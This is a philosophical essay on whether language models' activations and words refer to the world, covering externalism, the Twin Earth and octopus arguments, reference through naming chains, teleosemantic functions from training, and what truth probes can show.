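Chalmers raises the externalist objection to his own project. He reasons that if human beliefs depend on the environment, as the Twin Earth case suggests, an AI system's attitudes probably do too. An interpreter who knows only the system's computational state will then lack some of the information needed to determine its attitudes.

Chalmers's first answer is to give the interpreter the missing facts. He adapts radical interpretation, a project that Donald Davidson named in 1973 and David Lewis revised a year later. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. Lewis imagined working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, starting only from the facts about Karl as a physical system. If those facts cover only what is inside Karl's body, externalists will say that they don't settle whether he has beliefs about water or about XYZ.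 In Chalmers's version for AI, the interpreter starts with a system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with any relevant facts about its environment. The twin models' environments contain different liquids, so the interpreter could attribute different beliefs to them.

The reply accepts the moderate argument and explains what to do about it. Chalmers acknowledges that it is not obvious in advance how to specify the environmental facts, and that some of them may be unknown.

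Specifying the facts looks like the more serious problem. The causal chain leading to an activation in a model might include the water in a lake, people who drank from the lake, sentences they wrote, and files containing those sentences. It is unclear which of these the model's state is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes the same problem for perception. A dog causes brain activity through reflected light and an image on the retina, and it is not clear why the dog, rather than the light or the image, should determine the content. With a list of everything in a model's environment, the interpreter would still need a theory of which facts matter.

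An interpreter can often report a belief correctly without knowing the facts that determine its content. Lewis wanted to state Karl's beliefs in the interpreter's language as well as in Karl's. An interpreter on Earth in 1750 could say "The model believes that water fills the oceans" without having heard of hydrogen. If the model has the belief, her report is correct, because her word "water" and the model's are connected to the same lakes. She would be wrong if she said this of the model on Twin Earth, for the same reason that Putnam's visitors were wrong at first about the liquid there.

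Researchers who probe a model trained on recent text in their own language are in a similar position to the interpreter on Earth, because they share most of the relevant surroundings and usage with the people who wrote the text. They would have to be more careful with a model trained only on medieval medical books, since the name of a disease might have referred to different illnesses then.

Chalmers also suggests using narrow content, or descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", when the environmental facts are unavailable.

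### The strong argument

Giving an interpreter more facts about the environment would be useless if a model lacked the connections to it that beliefs require. The strong argument says that models trained only on text do lack them:

1. A state is about something in the world only if the system that has it is related to that thing in the right way, for example by perceiving it or acting on it.
2. A model trained only on text is not related in the right way to water, cities or diseases.
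3. A belief about water, cities or diseases has to be about those things.
4. Therefore, such a model has no beliefs about them, and a probe cannot find any.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this position. It accepts that models can develop internal representations that systematically track features of the world, and cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that Meta's Llama-2 models represent places and times along linear directions. But it objects that models acquire such representations by predicting text rather than through "embodied action, social participation, or truth-governed inquiry", which it says externalists regard as decisive for meaning. There are older arguments of this kind. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could mean anything, and many researchers have concluded that symbols need a causal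 link to the world through the senses.

The twin models do not support the strong argument. They are supposed to have beliefs about different liquids, which requires the model on Earth to be related in the right way to H2O and the model on Twin Earth to XYZ. If the strong argument is sound, neither model has any beliefs about a liquid. A critic of probing can use the moderate argument as a fallback, but cannot consistently accept the strong argument and also claim that the twin models have different beliefs about liquids.

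The classic thought experiments also don't show that perception or action is necessary for content. In the elm and beech case, Putnam relied on other people's ability to tell the trees apart. The cases don't settle which relations to the world are enough. Anyone who concludes that perception or action is necessary needs a further theory that excludes text.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers distinguishes weak externalism, the claim that some thought depends on relations to the environment, from strong externalism, the claim that all thought does. He finds the weak claim very plausible and the strong claim much less so. Putnam's and Burge's cases do not suggest that a thinker who has no senses and defers to nobody would be unable to think that two plus two is four. He argues that such a thinker could even have thoughts about the outside world, such as the thought that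 something exists which causes its own thoughts. If he is right, a model could have some general beliefs about the world without any special relation to water or Paris, but these are not the beliefs that a typical truth probe is meant to detect.

One could also argue in reverse, starting from what models know. Many models answer correctly when asked for the capital of France, so people naturally say that they know it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that knowledge is usually thought to be a kind of belief, so a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France also believes it. Someone who is confident that models have such knowledge should conclude that training on text provides whatever relation to Paris a belief requires. This reply is not very strong, because people who accept the strong argument will say that the model gives the right answer without literally knowing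 it, but it does show that the premise about text needs its own argument.

The premise about text also does not clearly fit models that process text, images and sound. Whether these models have senses depends on what counts as a sense, and Chalmers notes that text is already an input from outside the model.

### What the premises depend on

The two arguments have different weak points, so different questions bear on them:

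- **Content depends on outside facts.** If models also have narrow content, this premise could be true and yet matter little for some uses of probes, such as lie detection.
- **A probe's score depends only on the activation.** This is true by construction, and interventions do not get around it. If researchers make the same change to identical activations in the twin models, the outputs will change in the same way. Interventions bear instead on whether the state that a probe has found is a representation or a belief at all.
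- **To identify a belief, one has to identify its content.** Even if everyone agrees about a model's surroundings, a direction might separate true statements from false ones in one set of sentences and fail in another. It might also track something other than truth.
- **A model trained only on text lacks the right relations to the world.** This depends on whether words can pass on their reference through training text, and on whether training can give a model's states the function of representing the world. These are separate questions. Millière and Buckner think that the training text arguably gives models an indirect causal link to the world, but they doubt that predicting the next token is enough to give internal states such a function.

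## Whether a model trained on text can refer to things it has never met

According to the strong argument, a model trained only on text lacks the relation to water, cities and diseases that it would need to have beliefs about them. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known defence of this premise in 2020, using a story about an octopus.

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, but it cannot see the islands or anything on them. Eventually it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, and when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that this is a great idea, because B used to respond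 to A's other ideas that way. But when a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. As Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, they defined form as marks, bytes and other observable signs, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

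Part of the octopus story is out of date. Current models give sensible advice about bears and catapults because their training text contains a great deal about both, whereas the octopus overheard only two islanders. A sceptic can still say that the advice is not really about bears. The octopus has never encountered a stick and could not pick one out if shown it, and a model trained only on text has never encountered one either.

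### Words with histories

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) use externalism to defend the possibility that a language model's words refer. They note that Bender and Koller asked whether a system could learn how words relate to things, but did not directly consider whether its output could be meaningful without such learning. A word might refer to something even if the system that produced it never learned the connection.

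Suppose ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts a friend the same words. The trail means nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since the proof was Gödel's.

Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, and he could not tell the two men apart. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke differs from the ants because of the history behind his use of the name, not because of his knowledge or experience. His use goes back through the article and earlier speakers to Peano himself, in the kind of chain Kripke described.

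A model trained on the same article gets the name from the same chain. Sceptics describe the model's input as mere form and point out that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have used the strings in training text to refer to things. The history of that use can fix what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to it. Luke is also wrong about the history of "Peano", since he thinks it leads back to whoever proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.

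One might object that Luke is in a much better position than the model. He borrowed one name, but he has seen people and written proofs, and he can connect many of his other words to things himself, whereas a model borrows every word. Mandelkern and Linzen's last example seems designed to meet this objection. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy could refer to Peano.

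That seems right, but Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out, so the example may be persuasive partly because he has a mind. Still, if Izzy can refer to Peano, then referring to something does not generally require perceiving it, and a sceptic needs another reason to exclude models. Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense. They take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, but do not claim to have settled the matter.

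### Which words the argument covers

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss only names and natural-kind terms. The history of "Peano" leads back to a person and that of "water" to a liquid, but it is unclear what the history of "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" would lead back to. Baggio and Murphy suggest that these words lead to concepts rather than things in the world. Other words depend on where the speaker is or whom the speaker has in mind. When a model outputs "here", there is no obvious place for the word to refer to, and "us" is hard to interpret without knowing whom the speaker means.

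They are right about "here" and "us". The objection is weaker for "democracy", because externalists do not rely only on chains that end in an object. Burge's sofa case does not involve a natural kind, and his arthritis case depends on how other people use a word. Someone could also be wrong about what counts as a democracy and still have beliefs about democracy. Truth probes mostly deal with easier words, as in "The city of Paris is in France", which contains two names and no "here" or "us". Rhee describes a 2025 argument in which Koch claims only that models inherit the reference of proper names and certain related terms. That would be enough to cover many of the statements in probing experiments.

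Baggio and Murphy also disagree with externalists on a more basic point. They think that people, rather than words, refer to things, and that Luke's message differs from the ants' trail only because readers respond to it differently. They imagine a model trained on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. Even if it were as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia, they think we obviously could learn nothing about reference from it. But an externalist can agree that this model's words do not refer, because ant trails have no history of reference. The example fits the appeal to history quite well, although it is strange that two equally fluent models should differ in this way.

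Denying that a model's words refer also creates a problem, which Baggio and Murphy acknowledge. If "Peano" refers to nobody when a model writes a biography of him, it is hard to say that the mistakes in the biography are false. They propose that the text can be about Peano, or about electrons, without the model or its words referring to them. It is unclear how much this concedes to externalists, since a sentence that can be false because of what electrons are like already has much of what they wanted from reference.

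### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag does not think history is enough even for "water". He calls the view that a word's history settles its reference "naïve externalism", and tests it using a theory of explanation. On this theory, asking why something happened always means asking why it happened rather than something else, and a good answer cites a difference between the two. Paresis, for example, is a disease that only people with untreated syphilis can get, and most of them don't. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, John's untreated syphilis explains the difference if the other two never had it, but not if all three did.

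The history of the word "water" can explain why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since only H2O was in the lakes where people learned the word, but not why it refers to H2O and not to oxygen, which was present wherever H2O was. Adding that someone once pointed at a sample and named it doesn't solve the problem, because the sample contained oxygen too.

Deferring to chemists looks more promising, since they apply "water" to pure samples of H2O and never to pure samples of oxygen. But chemists also call drinking water "water", though it is not pure, so other speakers would have to defer only to their scientific usage. Scientific usage varies too. A chemist who needs a warm water bath uses "water" less exactly than one whose experiment is sensitive to isotopes. Ostertag doubts that speakers could defer to only the right uses without the beliefs and abilities that naïve externalism was supposed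 to make unnecessary.

This is a good objection to the claim that history alone determines reference. But human speakers face the same problem, and something evidently solves it for them, because "water" does not refer to oxygen. Perhaps the intentions of earlier speakers solve it. If so, those intentions may have fixed the word's reference before it appeared in any training text, and a model would only have to inherit that reference.

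Ostertag's other point, about inheritance itself, is more of a threat. Kripke's chains depend on each speaker's intention to keep a name's reference. Ostertag accepts that models' output could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deferring to anyone, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Whether a model can defer

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this difficulty. They reject the idea that speakers must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. A more plausible requirement is that speakers intend a word to refer to whatever its history in their community determines. This intention cannot involve explicit thoughts about communities and reference, because small children use names successfully without such thoughts. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have an implicit intention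 of this kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model trained on text cannot refer to things it has never met. They first argue that meaning requires intentions. In their example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge her statement false, even though her words have a true interpretation that her listeners would find more natural. They conclude that her intention helps determine what "bat" means there. They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could have endlessly many meanings and a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions.

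The intention can be very simple. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Lucy, who is in the same position as Luke. She defers to the page where she read about Peano if she acquired a concept from it, can combine that concept with others, and is disposed to use the name to express the resulting thoughts. If she later named her aardvark "Peano", a second concept would explain her use of the name for the pet.

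They give several reasons why a model has nothing comparable:

- The software that splits text into tokens often produces fragments with no meaning of their own.
- A transformer can also process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they encode language.
- "Bat" has a single vector, whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- Training adjusts a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about tokens.

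The claim about "bat" is true only of the embedding. In later layers, the activation for "bat" after "the vampire" can differ from the one after "the cricket". Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense. The point about proteins is not very strong either, since a nerve cell carries no label showing whether it processes speech or smells. Fragments may not matter if later layers combine them.

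The reason based on training is harder to dismiss because it concerns the function of a model's internal states. If they serve only to predict tokens, it is unclear why they should count as being about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that readers merely pretend that a competent speaker produced the output. They call the meaning readers attribute this way "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn a lot from it.

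### Externalism without intentions

One could instead hold that reference requires an intention in humans but not in general. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that existing externalist theories are modelled too closely on humans and need adapting before they are applied to AI. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The network's history may answer her question, though its internal calculations do not. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases to match the scores that human assessors had given, and with other training data the same program could have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

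Cappelen and Dever propose that a name used by a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information the system received in training. On this principle, "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano if most of the information the model associates with the name, true or false, came from him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are named "Muhammad". If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model associates with that name, it will refer to him even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score. A defender could say that the relevant information is whatever the model associates with the name in that context. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that many things have a dominant cause without representing it, such as a footprint, which doesn't refer to the foot that made it.

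In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) avoids some of this trouble by separating the question of what gives a mental state its content from the question of what makes a use of language meaningful. Philosophers have usually tried to show that models meet the conditions for mental content. Grindrod doubts that pre-training gives a model's states the right kind of function to have such content, but thinks the model's output can be meaningful anyway, because speakers rely on a language that already exists. Intentions may have been necessary to set up the language's conventions without being necessary each time someone follows them.

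Grindrod develops this using Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers can recognize the thing named and add new information about it, as Aristotle's friends could. Consumers pick up the information that circulates with the name, as everyone who talks about Aristotle now has to. A model would be a consumer of every name it uses, so it would depend on human speakers, but its words could still refer. Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, but Grindrod deliberately drops this condition.

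He gets a similar result from Ruth Millikan's theory, in which a word's meaning comes from the purpose that explains why people keep reproducing it. A model outputs a word because of patterns in how people have used it, so the word's purpose helps explain the output. This isn't true of an ant that traces the shape of a word by coincidence.

### Copies and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald consider how much can be explained without attributing attitudes to models. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative meaning, because the copy gets its meaning from a text someone wrote.

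Models also produce sentences that nobody has written before. Suppose a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another at random. It might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the sentence's structure. A program that picks single words at random could output a sensible sentence only by luck, and Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole would mean nothing. They think that language models reliably preserve "intelligibility", the property of being understandable to a person. Models trained on ordinary text output intelligible text, but they would output gibberish if trained on gibberish.

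Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are not sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its text would have the same weights as one trained on English. But speakers of English* could understand their own text, so the example changes the text's meaning while leaving it intelligible. An externalist would expect the words of two models with the same weights to differ in meaning in such a case, as with the twin models.

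Reference is harder to explain as copying when the name is new. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who had joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think this name refers to Robespierre, although nobody in the training text had used it for him.

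Human intentions might still explain this, and Lederman and Mahowald consider whose they could be. They could be those of the people who rate outputs in post-training, but models trained without ratings could probably invent names about as well. If the developers' intentions mattered, the same model could refer if one team built it as a chatbot but not if another built it to measure the probabilities of sentences. The user's intentions cannot be essential either, since a random process might generate the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find it more promising to appeal to readers, as Cappelen and Dever do when they favour interpretations that maximize the interpreter's knowledge. But this seems too generous. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet nights, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be using an English word.

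New names would be easy to explain if models had intentions. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models might have them according to interpretationism, which says that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many different circumstances and is easy to use. Explaining a purchase of coffee by a desire for coffee meets this standard, but explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground does not. Interpretationism does not require any particular internal state to correspond to a belief, so a model could believe that Paris is in France even if no direction in its activations represented that belief. Failing to find such a direction would not show that the model lacked the belief.

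The Robespierre example is less clear than it looks, because much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who served with Robespierre on the Committee of Public Safety and went to the guillotine with him. If "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something must determine this. It might be what the model would output if asked who Starlight really was. It might also be an activation that already carried information about Robespierre when the model produced the name, which researchers could look for.

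### From words to activations

Even if all the words in a model's output refer, its activations may not. A photocopier can produce a page on which "Shakespeare" refers to the poet, although nothing in its circuits represents him. Grindrod's position allows for this, since he thinks a model's output can be meaningful even if its internal states have no content. The reverse is also possible, since a rat presumably has internal states that represent places but has no words.

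Truth probes make the gap especially clear, because researchers supply the sentences. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the name refers to Paris because people wrote the sentence, whichever model processes it. To show that the activation a probe reads is also about Paris, researchers would have to establish some connection between the name and that activation.

Rhee tries to describe how a word's link to a thing affects a model's computations, which he thinks externalists leave unexplained. He also thinks a single link is too simple. People keep track of Paris through what he calls a referential profile, a pattern of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections. They know it as the capital of France and the home of the Louvre, and they distinguish it from Paris, Texas. These habits affect what people write, which affects the model's weights and, through them, its activations and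 output.

For one step in this chain, Rhee gives the formula that governs how training changes the score z of each possible next token v:

∂L/∂z_v = p_v − y_v

L is the model's prediction error, p_v is the probability it gave to v, and y_v is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token. Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1. The formula gives −0.3 for "France" and 0.1 for "Texas". Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the error, so it raises the score for "France" and lowers the one for "Texas". Passages about the town in Texas have the opposite effect in their own contexts. Over many passages, the weights come to produce different activations for "Paris" depending on which place the text is about.

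Rhee's most striking evidence is a 2024 experiment by Anthropic researchers, who found an internal feature of their model Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the feature, the model produced text about the bridge in a wide range of contexts. Rhee takes this as a strong reason to say that models have a machine-specific kind of reference. The experiment shows that the feature affects what the model outputs about the bridge. But a twin model, trained on identical text that was about a different bridge, would respond in the same way, so the experiment cannot show on its own which bridge the feature represents. Nor can it show that the feature represents a bridge rather than just the way people write about one.

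To connect a name with an activation, researchers could first check that the activation varies with the thing named and not only with the word. It should be similar for "Paris" and "the French capital", and different for Paris, Texas. They could then change the activation and see whether the model's use of the name changes accordingly. If the activation passes both tests, and the model learned it from text in which people used "Paris" to refer to the French city, one could argue that the activation inherits its content from the name whose use it controls.

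This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Lucy. She acquired her concept from a page about Peano, combines it with other concepts, and uses the name because she has that concept. By their standard, then, whether a model can defer is partly an empirical question. Researchers could tell a model that someone has an aardvark named Peano, then check whether it has separate states for the aardvark and the mathematician. If changing one of these states altered only what the model wrote about the aardvark, the model would have something that works rather like Lucy's second concept.

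Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that these states only track two patterns in the use of a word. The tests would show where a state came from and what it does, but not why its content should be Peano himself rather than the texts that mention him. Anyone who thinks the content is Peano needs a reason to say that the state's function is to track him.

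## Whether training gives internal states the function of representing the world

A state's function might give us a reason to say that it is about Peano rather than the texts that mention him. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of carrying information about, and functions usually come from a history of selection or learning. Language models did not evolve, but training repeatedly adjusts them according to how well they perform.

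### Frogs, flies and pellets

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts still exist because pumping helped animals survive. On the leading theory of biological functions, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped develop, this history makes pumping the heart's function. The noise carries information that a doctor with a stethoscope can use to find a faulty valve, but informing doctors is not a function of the heart.

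The standard example in teleosemantics is a frog catching flies. When something small and dark moves past, certain cells in the frog's brain fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. Ancestral frogs with such cells caught more flies and left more offspring. The cells therefore have the function of carrying information about flies, and they represent a fly when they fire.

This also explains how a frog can be wrong. Suppose the frog snaps at a lead pellet thrown past it. Pellets did nothing for the frog's ancestors, so the cells have failed to perform their function and have misrepresented the pellet as a fly. If the cells represented whatever makes them fire, they would represent flies and pellets alike, and the frog would never make a mistake. A state can fail most of the time and still keep its function. Prey animals raise many false alarms, because missing one predator could be fatal, but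 the alarms still represent predators.

Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's cells represent. Millikan looks at the systems that use the signal. The frog's stomach benefits only when the tongue brings back food, so on her view the signal represents food. Neander looks at what the visual system has the function of responding to. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, she concludes that the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Nicholas Shea asks which property of the targets explains why frogs kept snapping at them. Small dark things fed frogs only because most of them were flies, so he favours "fly" or "nutritious object". A similar disagreement arises for language models, whose internal states might represent truth or the things that usually go with it.

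In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea also allows a state to get its function through learning from feedback or by contributing to the persistence of a single organism or system, not only through natural selection. If natural selection were the only source of functions, teleosemantics would exclude language models from the start.

### What training selects

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of selection. A training algorithm measures the model's errors with a number called the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Weights that reduce the loss tend to stay, much as traits that help animals reproduce tend to spread. The function of a set of weights therefore depends on its role in reducing the loss. They note that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They don't think this distinction matters,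 because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

Another difference, which might matter more, is that natural selection acts on many competing animals, while training changes a single set of weights, with no competing models. If functions required competition, training could not create them. But learning from feedback doesn't require competition. A rat, for example, can learn to press a lever for food without competing with other rats.

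A further complication is that training can preserve only the weights, not the activations they produce for each text. Natural selection likewise favoured the frog's cells, not any particular occasion on which they fire. An activation can therefore get a function from the weights that produce it, if training settled on those weights because of the information such activations carried.

A truth direction might not have a function of this kind. Researchers find the direction by fitting a probe to a model that has already been trained. The activation's position along that direction may carry a lot of information about truth and still be a by-product, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps. It has the function of carrying this information only if doing so helped reduce the loss during training.

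### The vector grounding problem

When Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything, he imagined a system that knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) similarly ask how a vector in a language model could be about dogs or uranium, independently of what people read into it, when the model relates it only to other vectors.

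The obvious answer is to give the model a camera, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think this misses the point. If a system links the word "football" to stored images of a pitch, it has linked one representation to another, and something must still make the images be about football pitches. They conclude that sensory input is neither necessary nor sufficient. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), instead gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world:

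1. The state stands in appropriate causal and informational relations to that thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

They argue that text can provide the causal relations, through the same kind of testimony by which most people know of enriched uranium.

The condition on selection is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument appeals to post-training for factual accuracy, and one of their examples is direct preference optimization, a common method that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, someone has marked one response as better. Let r₁ be the probability that the model now gives the better response, divided by the probability it gave that response before post-training, and let r₂ be the same ratio for the other response. The loss for the pair is

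L = −ln( r₁^β / (r₁^β + r₂^β) )

where β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the model starts by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4. The rater prefers "Canberra". At first both ratios are 1, so L = −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, then r₁ = 1.5 and r₂ = 0.6. With β = 1, L = −ln(1.5/2.1), or about 0.34.

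Training of this kind tends to preserve internal states that help the model answer accurately. If a state helps because it carries the information that Canberra is Australia's capital, Coelho Mollo and Millière think it acquires the function of carrying that information. When the state later leads the model to output "Sydney", it misrepresents the world, as the frog's cells do when a pellet flies past. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, because a state's content comes from what training selected it for.

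A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper objected that people also tune ordinary industrial controllers until they behave well. This is true, but it need not undermine Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because they claim only that some states of language models have content and deny that this is enough for understanding or a mind. One could say that a controller has very simple content too, much as Chalmers attributes generalized attitudes to a thermostat.

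### Pre-training and the hidden causes of text

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pre-training, which rewards a model only for predicting the next token. They argue that predicting text efficiently can require keeping track of what the text describes. Suppose there are 200 countries, and writers have 50 ways of saying which city is the capital of each. A model could memorize all 10,000 sentences, or it could store 200 pairs of a country and a city together with 50 sentence patterns. The second option takes far less space and also helps the model predict combinations that were not in its training data. Training therefore favours states that track what the various sentences describe.

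The clearest evidence comes from models trained on narrow domains. For example, the activations of models trained on Othello moves encode the board. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on symbols from artificial processes. Each process moved between hidden states, and its current state determined how likely each symbol was. Although the models received only the symbols, their activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, in the geometric pattern that theory predicted. The activations also carried information about future symbols beyond the next one.

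These results make it plausible that prediction can select for states that track something other than symbols. For ordinary text, though, it is unclear what those states would track. The immediate cause of a sentence about Australia is a writer, who may be wrong. If many writers think that Sydney is the capital, the 200 pairs that best predict their sentences will include Australia and Sydney. A model that stored the true pairs would also need a way to account for writers' mistakes. The pairs might also connect only words, in which case the model would save just as much space without representing any city.

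Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that pre-training probably gives a model's internal states content about the world only in limited domains. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can set up a temporary task that depends on the world, such as turning colour words into numerical colour codes, and so select suitable activation patterns while the model runs. This is a very loose sense of selection, since nothing about the task persists after the model finishes processing the text.

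### Facts or beliefs about facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have trouble meeting the condition on selection. On its account, activations in a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together. Post-training then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgments of the model's outputs. The activations don't represent the world at either stage, on this view.

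The formula for direct preference optimization illustrates the challenge. It includes which response the rater preferred but not which city is Australia's capital, so a rater who thought the capital was Sydney would have trained the model in the opposite direction.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers. They accept 900 true answers and 40 false ones, and they reject 50 false answers and 10 true ones. Their feedback agrees with the facts in 950 cases but with their own beliefs in all 1,000. The 40 false answers they accept receive the same reward as the 900 true ones. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs perfectly would therefore have led to more reward than one that tracked the truth perfectly.

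In post-training, truth affects the outcome only by affecting what raters believe. The frog's case is importantly different, because flies nourish the frog and pellets don't, regardless of what any observer believes.

A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that human learning often works the same way. A child learns the word "uranium" from adults whose corrections depend on their own beliefs, but it would be odd to conclude that she can think only about what adults believe. The facts also help explain the raters' feedback, because most raters who believe that Canberra is Australia's capital believe it because it is, and some will have looked it up. Saying only that training selected for tracking the raters' beliefs leaves out the facts that helped produce those beliefs.

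Neither answer seems right for every kind of error. If raters make scattered mistakes, the simplest pattern in their feedback is still roughly the truth, and a state that tracked the truth would explain most of the model's success. If nearly all raters share a mistake, training consistently rewards it, and it is hard to see why the resulting state would have the function of tracking the fact. A model's training history could therefore give one state different contents for different subjects.

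*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have some kinds of competence in dealing with the world, including understanding, without having states directed at the world. Its negative conclusion about representation is therefore compatible with a generous view of models' abilities. The conclusion would still count against using a truth probe to find out how a model takes the world to be.

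### Correspondence with the facts

Some researchers argue that models represent the world because their activations mirror its structure. A street map represents a city partly because points close together on the map stand for places close together in the city. The mirroring can be more abstract. Each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, even when the cells are not next to each other.

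In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in BERT and two other language models trained on text with the way people perceive colours. They found a modest match, in that words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations.

A structural match alone does little to show that a model's internal states represent the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that structures often match by accident. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. A match with the world can also be a side effect of a match with text. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model whose activations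 mirrored the statistics of colour words would also mirror the similarities between the colours.

Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, meaning that later processing is sensitive to the internal structure and the system's success depends on how closely that structure matches what it represents. There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found a vector that led a model to output "Warsaw" when added to its activation for "Poland". Adding the same vector to activations for other countries tended to produce their capitals, such as "Beijing" for China, but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

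Whether success depends on the match is a harder question, because we first have to say what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write next.

Following Shea, Williams uses training history to decide between the tasks. Pre-training rewards probable text whether or not it is true, so a base model, which has had only pre-training, has the task of predicting text. Post-training on human ratings selects against some outputs because they are false or inappropriate, so Williams thinks it can give a model tasks that include tracking the truth. But his own example could also support the view that post-training directs a model towards human beliefs rather than the truth, because raters who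 had not heard about Kraków either would have rewarded "Warsaw" too.

The task of predicting text doesn't determine what a base model's internal states represent. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might start from the actual capitals and then introduce mistakes, or it might rely throughout on which words occur together. Williams suggests comparing these possibilities using cases where word statistics differ from the facts. Many texts mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, for example, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's output more. Improvement would mean more probable text for a base model and more accurate answers for a post-trained model.

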